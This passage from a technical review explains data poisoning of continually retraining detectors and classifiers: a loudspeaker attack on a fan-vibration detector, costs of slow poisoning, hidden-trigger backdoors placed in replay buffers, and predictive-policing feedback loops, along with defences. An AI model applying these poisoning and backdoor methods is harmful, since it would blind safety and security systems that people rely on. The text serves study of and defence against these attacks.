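The evidence comes from only one type of fault on one laboratory rig with one normal state, and the researchers report no success rate over repeated runs. They set the error threshold by hand. The tone was audible, so a person nearby might have noticed it. The researchers say ultrasound would also work, although the chip responded to it less strongly.

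The detector's calculations also ran on a PC, using recorded data. In the published peer-review record, Ino and colleagues say they did this to make the results reproducible, and that earlier studies had run the same algorithms on the small boards in real time. When a reviewer asked for a test with several normal states, they replied that the number of normal states makes no difference, because the attacker needs only one extra model. That seems right, because the detector uses only the smallest error.

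More importantly, the attack works only if the attacker knows what the fault looks like in the spectrum and has a loudspeaker near the sensor during the training period. A factory could guard the machine for that time. But Sunaga and colleagues also describe a version in which the drift test starts retraining automatically, so the attacker could strike at any time.

### Why forgetting makes slow poisoning cheap

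The loudspeaker caused a change large enough to set off the drift test. An attacker can also change the readings so gradually that each new one still looks normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how many false readings this takes. Their detector is simpler than an autoencoder. It keeps an average of past readings, accepts any new reading within a distance *r* of that average, and updates the average with each accepted reading.

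Suppose a fault produces readings 4*r* from the average. To get them accepted, the attacker has to move the average 3*r* towards them. A false reading has no effect if the detector rejects it, so the attacker does best to place each one exactly at the edge of the accepted range, in the direction of the fault. The edge moves with the average, so the next false reading can go a little further.

If the detector keeps all its data, each new reading counts for less than the one before. Starting from *n* genuine readings, the *i*-th false reading moves the average by *r*/(*n* + *i*). After *i* false readings, the average has moved by

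*r* × [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)] ≈ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Moving it by *k* radii therefore takes about *n*(e<sup>*k*</sup> − 1) false readings.

If the detector instead keeps a fixed number of readings, *n*, each new reading has a weight of 1/*n* and moves the average by *r*/*n*. Moving the average by *k* radii then takes only *kn* false readings. This count is exact if the detector makes room by giving all its old data slightly less weight, and holds on average if it drops a reading at random. Kloft and Laskov conclude that dropping the oldest reading is no safer.

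For *n* = 1,000, the costs are:

| How far the average has to move | False readings if the detector keeps all data | False readings with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

With one reading per second, moving the average by 3 radii would take 50 minutes with the fixed window and a little over five hours with all the data. Moving it by 5 radii would take 83 minutes and 41 hours, respectively. Keeping all the data therefore offers little protection against faults that resemble normal vibration, at least on a fast sensor. At the warehouse's 1,000 shifts a year, moving the average by 3 radii would take three years with the fixed window and 19 years with all the data.

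Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored reading most similar to the new one, which should keep the stored readings varied. The number of false readings an attacker needed still grew only in proportion to how far the detector's definition of normal had to shift. When they tested a detector trained on 250 real web requests, each of 20 known attacks could get past it after the attacker added false requests equal to at most 35% of the training set.

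A detector that keeps every reading has the opposite problem, because it adapts to genuine changes as slowly as it adapts to faults. If it has 100,000 old readings and the site changes, the next 1,000 readings move the average only about 1% of the way to its new value.

Forgetting old data can also do harm without an attacker. In Yamada and Matsutani's tests on a set of network traffic records, a detector that continuously forgot old data was right 65.7% of the time. A version without forgetting or a drift test reached 83.5%, and one that retrained only after their test detected drift reached 96%. The first detector started getting worse before the traffic changed, which they attribute to the difficulty of setting the right forgetting rate.

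### When the attacker controls only part of the data

The calculation so far assumes that every new reading comes from the attacker. If genuine readings keep arriving as well, they pull the average back. Suppose a fraction ν of the readings is false. On average, these push the average away by ν*r*/*n* per reading. Once it has moved by *D* radii, the genuine readings pull it back by (1 − ν)*Dr*/*n*. The two forces balance at

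*D* = ν/(1 − ν).

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the average by about 0.05 radii, and one who controls half can move it by 1 radius. Moving it by 3 radii would take 75% of the data.

For the 20 web attacks, they calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. These shares are small because the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted range. The formula was accurate in a simulation of the attack that required 15.2%, where poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

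The limit depends on the detector continuing to accept genuine readings. As the average moves, some genuine readings fall outside the accepted range and no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms. If the detector rejects too many genuine readings (the threshold was 0.5% in their tests), it automatically rolls back to a safe earlier version and stops learning for a while.

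Neither protection would have stopped the loudspeaker attack. The attacker controlled every reading from the only sensor while the loudspeaker was on. Genuine readings from the healthy fan could not have repaired the damage later, even if training had continued, because they would have gone to the first model and left the poisoned one unchanged. The healthy fan also set off no false alarms that could have triggered a rollback.

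### The same damaged fan as a fault and as drift

A detector that retrains itself after drift can learn a fault as normal without any attacker. In the research behind the fan detector, Yamada and Matsutani tried their drift test on recordings of a healthy fan followed by recordings of a fan with holes or a chip in a blade. The test had to detect the change to the damaged fan as drift. Their method starts retraining on the new readings when it detects drift, so a device on that machine would have learned the damage as its new normal.

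Sunaga and colleagues used the same collection of recordings and the same two kinds of damage, but they counted an alarm as the correct response. Matsutani worked on both studies. The right response depends on why the vibration changed, which cannot be determined from the recordings alone.

In the design by Sunaga and colleagues, a person can press a "train" button to tell the device that the current vibration is the new normal. This works if the person knows that the machine is sound, but a user who presses the button to stop an annoying alarm could teach the device to treat a real fault as normal.

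Waiting longer before declaring drift helps only against short disturbances. With a window of 150 readings, Yamada and Matsutani's test did not detect a change that lasted 50 readings, but it did with windows of 10 and 50. The longer window also delayed detection of a sudden, lasting change from 53 readings to 160. An attacker who knows the window's length can keep the loudspeaker on for longer than that.

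Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, argue that existing drift tests cannot distinguish real drift from a false change made by an attacker. A false change can make a model adapt when it should not, or slow its adaptation to a real change. They separate attacks that corrupt individual records from attacks that imitate a whole new pattern, as the loudspeaker did. They built a drift test that gives less weight to records that look corrupted, and it performed well in their experiments. But such a test has little basis for rejecting false readings that agree with one another and with a real fault.

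### Defences tested since 2024

One approach is to train on deliberately poisoned examples so that the model learns to cope with them. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested this on five tree-based methods that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected devices. To each batch of training data, they added a version altered as the attack would alter it.

The defence raised one method's accuracy from 5.5% to 90.6% when every label in the training data was flipped, but cut it from 93.6% to 11.2% when there was no attack. This is probably because the data seem to have only two labels, so flipping a flipped label restores the correct one. On clean data, the same step adds a wrong label for every correct one. Such a defence is useful only to someone who already knows that an attack is happening. The undefended models were also a weak baseline, since three of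 the five scored the same on clean data as a model that gives every record the more common label.

The study also shows that poisoning can look like drift. For one method, a standard drift test raised no alarms on clean data, 15 when 40% of the labels were flipped, and 24 when 40% of the records contained added noise. If each alarm resets the model, an attacker can keep it from stabilizing. For another method, the test raised 13 alarms on clean data and 13 with 40% of the labels flipped, so counting alarms would not reliably reveal an attack.

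In *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025) try to protect the alarm threshold, using data from electricity meters in a neighbourhood of 200 houses. False readings during training widen the range that the detector accepts, so later electricity theft goes unnoticed. They changed the formula that sets the limits so that extreme training values have less influence, which reduced the impact of undetected attacks. The best formula depends on the strength of the poisoning, and the choice also affects the number of false alarms. Changing the formula would not have helped with the fans, because the loudspeaker attack added a model and did not change the threshold.

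Comparing several devices could help where a factory has many similar machines. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) describes a system that trains several small language models on partly overlapping groups of devices and treats growing disagreement between the models as a sign of poisoning. Vibration sensors could use the same idea, but they train in place because machines and rooms differ, so some disagreement between them is normal.

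*Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (Marinova, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves both the drift test and the training to a nearby server, which sends the device a new model only after detecting a shift. An operator could add a validation gate before the new model is sent. However, the system was built to save radio traffic. Its tests used photographs with artificial fog, frost and noise, and did not include an attacker. It also depends on the server receiving accurate labels in time, for example from people. Even accurate labels would not expose the loudspeaker attack, because the fan was healthy.

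A second source of measurements looks more promising. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes work in GuardAI, an EU-funded project on vehicles and drones, to expose tampering by comparing different sensors and viewpoints. On a factory machine, a second accelerometer might respond differently to the same tone, since even chips of the same model vary, and a microphone could pick up an audible tone directly. Nobody has tested either sensor against this attack.

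Extra sensors would make the attack harder, but they would not show whether a change they all register is harmless. A worn bearing and a new floor mounting can both permanently change a machine's vibration, and every sensor on the machine may record the change correctly. Before the device learns the new pattern, someone has to find the cause by checking the maintenance log or inspecting the machine. If the machine is healthy but its readings look like those of a broken one, they should check the sensor next.

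## Image classifiers trained in successive rounds with poisoned or wrong labels

The fan detector limits forgetting by giving each vibration pattern its own small model. An image classifier usually stores everything in one network, so each round of training can overwrite what it learned before. Methods that prevent this can also preserve the effects of bad data.

Researchers mostly study the problem on photographs, using powerful graphics cards instead of edge devices. A common test uses CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The network trains on aircraft and cars in the first round, birds and cats in the second, and so on for five rounds. Afterwards it has to choose among all ten classes.

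### Two remedies for forgetting

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. With replay, the network also trains on stored examples from earlier rounds. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as

*L*<sub>t</sub>(θ) + (λ/*m*) Σ ℓ(*z*<sub>i</sub>; θ).

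Here θ stands for all the weights, *L*<sub>t</sub> is the loss on the current data, and ℓ is the loss on one of the *m* stored examples *z*<sub>i</sub>. The number λ sets how much the old examples count.

The other remedy keeps no old examples and penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), dates from 2017. After each round it saves every weight, θ*<sub>i</sub>, with an importance score, *F*<sub>i</sub>. In the next round it minimises

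*L*<sub>t</sub>(θ) + (λ/2) Σ *F*<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ*<sub>i</sub>)².

The score *F*<sub>i</sub> is high if small changes to the weight strongly affect the network's predictions on the old data. Suppose the new data alone would move two weights from 0 to 1, with a loss of (θ<sub>i</sub> − 1)²/2 for each. With λ = 1, each weight ends up at 1/(1 + *F*<sub>i</sub>). A weight with a score of 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with a score of 0.1 moves to 0.91.

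A related method, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), penalises changes to the network's outputs for the old classes. It runs the new images through a saved copy of the old network and trains the new network to produce similar outputs.

EWC and LwF suit a device that must not store reports about named workers, but replay often works much better. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, compared them on records of network traffic. The network had to recognise normal traffic and seven kinds of attack, which it met over four rounds. These are the accuracies after the last round:

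| Method | Normal traffic in the first round only | Normal traffic in every round |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.5% | 77.1% |
| EWC | 3.2% | 77.0% |
| LwF | 7.0% | 78.3% |
| Replay of 1% of each class | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Replay of 10% of each class | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The right-hand column is closer to conditions in the warehouse, where every round contains quiet shifts. The 77% in that column is less reassuring than it looks, because 77% of the test records were normal traffic and a detector that labelled everything as normal would have scored about the same.

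### Poisoning a single round

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied how much damage an attacker can do with access to only one training round. In their scenario, a developer trains a network on data from several suppliers, one of them malicious. This supplier does not know the network or the data in other rounds. It leaves all the labels correct and only applies ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, noise or reduced contrast.

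In the simplest attack, the supplier blurs every image in its round. In the "bait" attack, it blurs all the images in half of the classes. If it blurs the birds and leaves the cats sharp, for example, the network can tell them apart by the blur and may learn less about what birds and cats look like.

The researchers tested networks that store no old images. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images. For these two collections, the first round contained half of the classes and five further rounds shared the rest. With LwF, the accuracies after the last round were:

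| Images and attack | Earlier rounds | Poisoned round | Later rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-10, every image blurred | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, bait | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The figures for Tiny ImageNet are:

| Tiny ImageNet | Earlier rounds | Poisoned round | Later rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
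| No attack | 23.0% | 47.3% | 65.9% | 41.3% |
| Every image blurred | 12.5% | 23.3% | 58.6% | 29.7% |
| Bait | 17.5% | 33.9% | 62.0% | 35.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the bait attack lowered the network's accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on images from earlier rounds and 13.7 on images from later ones, although the attacker had not altered any of those images. When the researchers trained a network on all ten classes at once, the same blurred images lowered accuracy only on the two classes they belonged to. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that bait is the stronger attack, but on Tiny ImageNet, blurring every image did more damage in every column of the results table.

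EWC lost only 3.4 points overall to the bait attack on CIFAR-10. Even without an attack, it scored 11.6% on earlier rounds, barely better than guessing among ten classes. It therefore had little accuracy to lose on those rounds, and the small overall drop is not a sign of robustness.

LwF's penalty makes a network change less in each round, so a stronger penalty also makes it learn less from a poisoned round. On CIFAR-100, making the penalty ten times stronger reduced the damage to later rounds by about 40% but more than doubled the damage to earlier ones.

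The attacker has to corrupt nearly all the images in the chosen classes, because even heavy corruption had little effect when it covered less than about 90% of them. This would be hard for a supplier of photographs, but perhaps not for someone who files false incident reports. The warehouse gets about ten genuine reports a year. If its device retrains every week, one false report will often be the only incident in its round, though nobody has tested the attack on rounds that small.

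Blur can also get into the data without an attacker. If the dock camera fogs up on cold nights, when most incidents happen, the device receives blurred images of incidents and sharp images of quiet shifts. It could then learn to treat a foggy lens as a sign of danger.

A replay buffer of 2,000 clean images protected the other rounds almost completely. With this buffer, the bait attack on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on earlier rounds from 73.9% to 73.8%. Pawlak and colleagues call it unrealistic to guarantee a clean buffer, because the attacker may have supplied some of the stored images.

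### Detecting the poisoned round

A developer might hold back some images from each round to check the new network, but this attack blurs those images too. The network scored reasonably well on them and much worse on clean images, which the developer would not have.

Pawlak and colleagues instead measure how much a round changes the network. They describe their method in terms of "task vectors", which usually means the change in a network's weights, but their algorithm compares activations, the outputs of the network's layers:

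1. Save the weights, then train on the new round.
2. Run the round's images through the old and new networks and average the activations.
3. Measure the distance between the two averages layer by layer, keeping a running total.
4. If the total rises more steeply than it did for a round known to be clean, restore the saved weights and skip the new round.

To set the threshold, they trained several times on one clean early round, each time from a different random starting point. A threshold at the 90th percentile caught 85% of the rounds with every image blurred and 70% of the bait attacks. It wrongly rejected about 2% of clean rounds.

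The paper gives the test mix as 92% clean rounds and 8% poisoned ones, but its other percentages fit 45 clean and 20 poisoned rounds. Attacks would probably be much rarer in practice. If one round in 100 contained a bait attack, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and each false alarm would discard a round of clean data, which might include the first reports of a new hazard.

Earlier attacks usually required more access. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022) and *PACOL* (2023), Li and Ditzler assumed the attacker had access to the network and to several rounds of data. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) used a hidden trigger that the attacker also had to add to images after training. The attack by Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) needed only one round of data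 and no access to the network, but it worked on systems that replay artificially generated examples.

### A hidden trigger in the replay buffer

Replay retrains a model on stored records at each update, so it can preserve a backdoor as well as useful skills. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (Alfous and Kuniyilh, 2026) applies this argument to networks of sensors. An attacker might add a few records of a dangerous vibration to the replay buffer, each containing an extra frequency and labeled "normal". The model would keep training on those records even if that frequency never appeared in new data. Each bad record has more influence when the buffer is small.

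The researchers expect the problem to be worse in contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent similar examples in similar ways. Replay would then keep making the network's representations of trigger records more like those of genuinely normal records, and methods that preserve the arrangement of these representations would preserve the backdoor too. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment. Its ratings of the danger, from "moderate" to "very high", are the researchers' own judgements.

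How long a bad record stays depends on how the buffer replaces old records. In reservoir sampling, a common method, the *k*-th record enters a full buffer of size *m* with probability *m*/*k* and replaces one at random. Each record already in the buffer therefore stays with probability 1 − 1/*k*. Multiplying these probabilities gives *n*/*N* as the chance that a record present after *n* arrivals is still there after *N*. In the warehouse, a false record in the buffer after 1,000 shifts would have a 50% chance of still being there a year later, and a 20% chance four years later.

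Ariffin and colleagues measured the effect of a trigger on their network-traffic detector. Their attacker could edit the buffer but not the model. The trigger was a fixed change to packet timing, which a real attacker could produce by sending packets at a chosen pace. The researchers added it to some stored records and labelled those records as normal traffic.

Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%, but in the six valid measurements, 95% to 100% of the attacks with the trigger passed as normal. Three other measurements gave impossible success rates above 100%, because of small samples and test data that still contained earlier triggers. The experiment used a single random seed. The researchers rebuilt the buffer and reinserted the trigger after each round, so the results show what an attacker with continued access can do, but not how long one insertion would last.

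They also tried replacing every label in the buffer with a wrong one. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, which any operator would notice. They call this a 1% attack, but the 1% is the share of training data in the buffer, not the share of wrong labels.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) describes attacks designed to survive later training rounds, whether the classifier is trained with replay or weight penalties. The attacker must do more than supply false data. In one version the attacker alters how the software calculates the loss, and in the other the attacker controls a whole round of training.

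### Three kinds of honest mistake

Honest mistakes also follow patterns, which affect how much harm they do. Millunzi, in *Learning under Noise and Compositionality*, a doctoral thesis, distinguishes three:

- **Random noise** affects all labels equally. With *C* classes and an error rate of τ, a label is correct with probability 1 − τ and names each wrong class with probability τ/(*C* − 1). Example: a supervisor sometimes picks the wrong line from a menu.
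- **Class-dependent noise** varies with the true class. Example: many incidents go down as quiet shifts, but few quiet shifts go down as incidents.
- **Input-dependent noise** also varies with the individual case. Example: the night crew reports 6 of its 16 incidents, while the day crew reports all 4.

Wrong labels can also come from a model that labels its own factory images or from doctors who prevent the outcome a model predicted.

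Random noise is the easiest kind of label noise to cope with when there are many classes. With 100 classes and 40% noise, 60% of the cats still have the label "cat", while each wrong label appears on only about 0.4% of them. If every mislabeled cat is labeled "dog" instead, the split is 60 to 40. In the warehouse, where staff report half of the incidents, the split is 50 to 50, so the correct label has no majority.

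### How replay repeats a wrong label

Millunzi's experiments on CIFAR-100 have ten rounds, each with 5,000 new images that the network goes through 50 times. Ordinary replay adds an equally large batch from the buffer to every batch of new images. If the buffer holds 500 images, the network trains on each of them about 500 times per round. It therefore trains on a wrong label 50 times in the round where the image first appears, then about 500 times in every later round while the image stays in the buffer.

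The warehouse's rounds are much smaller. With 20 new shifts a week and a buffer of 200 records, the device would replay each stored record only a tenth as often as it trains on a new one. Over a year, these replays would still give a record about five times as much training as it received in its first week.

*Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021) reports that accuracy falls sharply as random noise rises from 0% to 60%, and suggests that wrong labels in the buffer are a main cause.

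Some replay methods make this worse by concentrating on examples whose loss has risen. If a stored photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", its loss rises as the network gets better at recognising cats. The method treats this rise as forgetting and replays the wrong label more often. Sun and colleagues reduce this effect by checking whether the loss on similar stored examples has risen too. Their method helps with isolated errors, but it cannot detect a group of similar records with the same wrong label.

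### Cleaning the buffer

Networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first and memorise mislabelled ones later, so a common filter keeps the examples with the smallest loss. The filter works less well after several rounds of training, because a network that has already learned useful features also fits wrong labels quickly.

Millunzi's remedy, which first appeared in *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024), makes the network forget on purpose:

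1. Train for one pass on new and stored examples, without changing the buffer.
2. Save the weights, then train for one pass on new examples only. The loss on stored examples with wrong labels tends to rise fastest.
3. During this second pass, consider only the quarter of new examples with the smallest loss for the buffer. When removing examples from the current round, favour those with a high loss.
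4. Restore the saved weights and repeat.

For examples from earlier rounds, the method instead tends to keep those with a high loss. The assumption is that it has already removed most of the wrong labels, so the remaining high-loss examples are probably difficult but correctly labelled. Half of the training passes serve only to clean the buffer, and the method discards their weights.

Millunzi tested a later version, EARL, on CIFAR-100 with three sources of wrong labels, and on animal photographs with labels from the web. The table gives the final accuracy of a standard replay method without and with cleaning, averaged over three runs:

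| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Buffer of 500 | Buffer of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors added by the researchers | 40% | 12.6% → 27.9% | 22.2% → 40.4% |
| Paid online workers | 40.2% | 25.5% → 30.7% | 34.7% → 38.5% |
| An image-recognition model | 35.3% | 30.5% → 33.2% | 39.3% → 41.0% |
| The web (animal photographs) | 8% | 31.9% → 34.2% | 37.3% → 38.7% |

Cleaning helped in every case, by 15 to 18 points for random errors but only 4 to 5 for human ones. Mistakes by people and models are often plausible, which makes them harder to separate from correct labels. In a separate test, the network took about 16 passes to forget randomly mislabelled images and about 39 to forget those that a model had mislabelled.

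The method could also remove the records that a safety device needs most. A batch of 32 warehouse shifts contains half a recorded incident on average. A network trained mostly on quiet shifts would usually have a small loss on those shifts and a large one on incidents, so the eight candidates for the buffer would probably all be quiet shifts. The buffer might have very few wrong labels but almost no incidents. Applying the rule to incidents separately would keep about four of the 15 incident reports a year.

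Another option is to delay adding new samples to the replay buffer. The malware detector in *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) does this because antivirus programs often change their verdict on a new file. A similar delay would give a warehouse time to investigate a report or correct its date, but it would not recover a near miss that nobody reported.

### How far image tests resemble incident reports

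CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, and researchers can score a network against reliable labels. The warehouse has 20 incidents a year, half of them unreported, and no complete list of what happened. Image tests also usually add new classes in each round, whereas the warehouse device keeps the same task, telling incidents from quiet shifts, while conditions change. It may therefore forget less than an image classifier, although the network-traffic results suggest that it would still forget rare events first.

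One class in the traffic data is as rare as the warehouse's incidents. Heartbleed, an attack that exploits a flaw in encryption software, accounts for only seven of the 683,167 training records. It first appears in the last round, so the experiment could not show whether replay would preserve it. It has two test records, so the detector's score on it could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

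## Police patrol software retrained on crime reports

In the image tests, researchers fixed each round of data in advance, so a network's mistakes could not change what it trained on next. A device that acts on its predictions can change its own training data. If the warehouse computer sends a safety officer to the shifts it rates as dangerous, the officer will log near misses on those shifts and none on the others. The device will then train on that log. Software that directs police patrols can create the same kind of feedback loop.

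This software ran centrally, not on edge devices. PredPol, one of the largest US vendors, divided a city into squares 500 feet wide, ranked them by predicted crime for every shift and gave officers a map of the top-ranked squares. The software is relevant here because it kept updating its predictions from new incident records, and its maps influenced where police collected some of those records. The records were also incomplete, since many victims never call the police.

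### Reported and discovered incidents

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents from discovered incidents. Reported incidents are crimes that residents tell the police about, for example by phone. Discovered incidents are crimes that officers observe where the software sent them. In the warehouse, the crew's own entries would be reported incidents and the safety officer's would be discovered incidents.

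PredPol's published formula, which comes from research on earthquake aftershocks, treats both kinds alike. It estimates the crime rate in a square at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e<sup>−ω(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>.

Here μ is the square's long-term rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents at times *t*<sub>i</sub>. Each incident raises the estimate by θω, and the increase decays at rate ω. With θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day, values chosen for illustration, one incident adds 0.03 expected crimes per day at first and half as much a week later. An incident that an officer recorded only because of yesterday's map raises the estimate as much as one that a resident reported.

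### The Oakland simulation

Interest in the loop began with Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, so they estimated the number of drug users in each part of Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

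Lum and Isaac then applied PredPol's formula to the police records for every day of 2011. The software would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This part of the study shows the formula reproducing the pattern in the records, without any feedback from its predictions.

To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added the extra incidents to the next day's training data. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares and the lower rate elsewhere kept growing. Because they chose the 20% figure themselves, the simulation shows how extra incidents affect the formula's predictions, but not how many extra incidents real patrols would find.

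### Two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The balls stand for past incident records, and a single officer patrols one area a day:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
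3. If the officer discovers one, add another ball of the same colour.
4. Repeat the next day.

Ideally, an area with a third of the crime would get a third of the patrols. The urn model fails to do this even when both areas have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of the patrols is equally likely, and the outcome depends on chance in the early draws.

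With unequal rates the outcome is certain, and worse. If a share *x* of the balls is red, the chance that the next added ball is red is

*x*λ<sub>A</sub> / (*x*λ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *x*)λ<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts half red. The probability that the next added ball is red is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.055) = 47.6%, which is A's share of the crime. But the new balls also reduce A's share of the patrols, so its share of later discoveries falls below 47.6%. For any mixture of the two colours, the probability of adding a red ball is lower than the current red share, *x*. The red share can therefore settle only at zero, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

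The long-run result can take a very long time to appear, however. In a rough calculation with average values, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would send only about 55% of patrols to B after 42 years. If the urn discarded a random old ball for each new one, it would reach 55% in under 12 years. Discarding old data speeds up the loop, just as it made slow poisoning of the vibration detector easier.

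Patrols also concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's estimates for two areas of Oakland, 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. Within 1,000 days, the model was assigning essentially all patrols to the first area, which should have received 56.7%, its share of the incidents.

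### When residents' reports count too

Reports from residents arrive whether or not an officer is nearby, so they hold the loop back. Let *w*<sub>d</sub> be the weight of discovered incidents and *w*<sub>r</sub> the weight of reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. If officers and residents both record crime at its true rate, the average number of balls added per day is

red: *w*<sub>r</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *x**w*<sub>d</sub>λ<sub>A</sub>

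black: *w*<sub>r</sub>λ<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *x*)*w*<sub>d</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>.

The mixture stops changing when the red share of the new balls equals the red share already in the urn. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

Δ*x*² − (Δ + *R*)*x* + *w*<sub>r</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> = 0,

where Δ = *w*<sub>d</sub>(λ<sub>B</sub> − λ<sub>A</sub>) and *R* = *w*<sub>r</sub>(λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>). The stable solution is

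*x* = ν − √(ν² − *w*<sub>r</sub>λ<sub>A</sub>/Δ), with ν = ½ + *R*/(2Δ).

Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, so that A has a third of the crime, and both kinds of record have a weight of 0.5. Then Δ = 0.05 and *R* = 0.15, and the equation becomes *x*² − 4*x* + 1 = 0. The solution is 2 − √3, so A gets 26.8% of the patrols instead of 33.3%. Other weights give these results:

| Weight of residents' reports | Area A's long-run share of patrols |
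|---|---|
| 100% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 31.0% |
| 50% | 26.8% |
| 25% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 0% | 0% |

Even a few crime reports keep area A from losing all its patrols, but it gets its fair share only if the software ignores crimes that officers discover on patrol.

### Discounting discoveries from often-visited areas

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some discoveries. After each discovery, it draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the correction keeps only 10% of A's discoveries, compared with 90% of B's. The average number of red balls added per day is *x*λ<sub>A</sub>(1 − *x*), and the average number of black balls is (1 − *x*)λ<sub>B</sub>*x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so the ratio of red to black balls added matches the ratio of the true crime rates.

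When the data also include crime reports, the correction discounts only the crimes that patrols discover and gives full weight to reports from the area that had no patrol that day. An operator can filter the records this way without changing the software. In 300 simulations of a year of PredPol, the share of patrols sent to each area varied widely between runs without the correction. With it, the shares stayed around the right values but were still noisy.

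The correction needs several assumptions:

- Officers on the spot discover crime at its true rate in every area, and residents report it at its true rate.
- The operator knows how likely each area was to get a patrol.
- Patrols do not change the amount of crime.

Ensign and colleagues call the first assumption crucial and accept that the correction may fail without it. If residents reported crime at its true rate, the operator could train on their reports and ignore discoveries. The correction is therefore most useful for incidents that people rarely report, such as drug offences or near misses in a warehouse.

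It also wastes data, which is a serious problem for a site with only 15 recorded incidents a year. A related method from survey statistics keeps every record and weights it by the inverse of the chance of a visit. But then an entry from an area with 10% of the visits, even a false one, counts nine times as much as an entry from an area with 90%.

### Three patrol methods in Baltimore

The urn model has only two areas, and their crime rates never change. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) instead replayed 300 days of real crime records from Baltimore, starting in January 2019. It compared PredPol's formula with two versions of hot-spot mapping, an older method that marks the places where past crimes were densest. One version used a month of records and the other at least a year.

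Each morning, a method distributed 40 or 400 officers among the neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in their neighbourhood, so *k* officers there detected it with a probability of 1 − 0.5<sup>*k*</sup>. The next day's training data included the detected crimes and, in half of the settings, residents' reports of a random 40% of all crimes. The researchers tested every combination with all types of crime and with aggravated assaults only, and simulated each of the resulting eight settings 20 times.

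Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average police share in five settings, and in police relative to crime in six. But its distribution of police among neighbourhoods became more uneven over time in all eight settings, compared with six for mapping with one month of records and three for mapping with the longer history. By the last day, mapping with the longer history was the most accurate method in six settings. A short trial could therefore have favoured the method that was deteriorating fastest.

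The direction of the drift depended on which crimes PredPol trained on. With aggravated assaults, its patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all types of crime they moved towards white ones in most settings. Sometimes the racial gap shrank for a while because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, and it might have grown again in a longer simulation.

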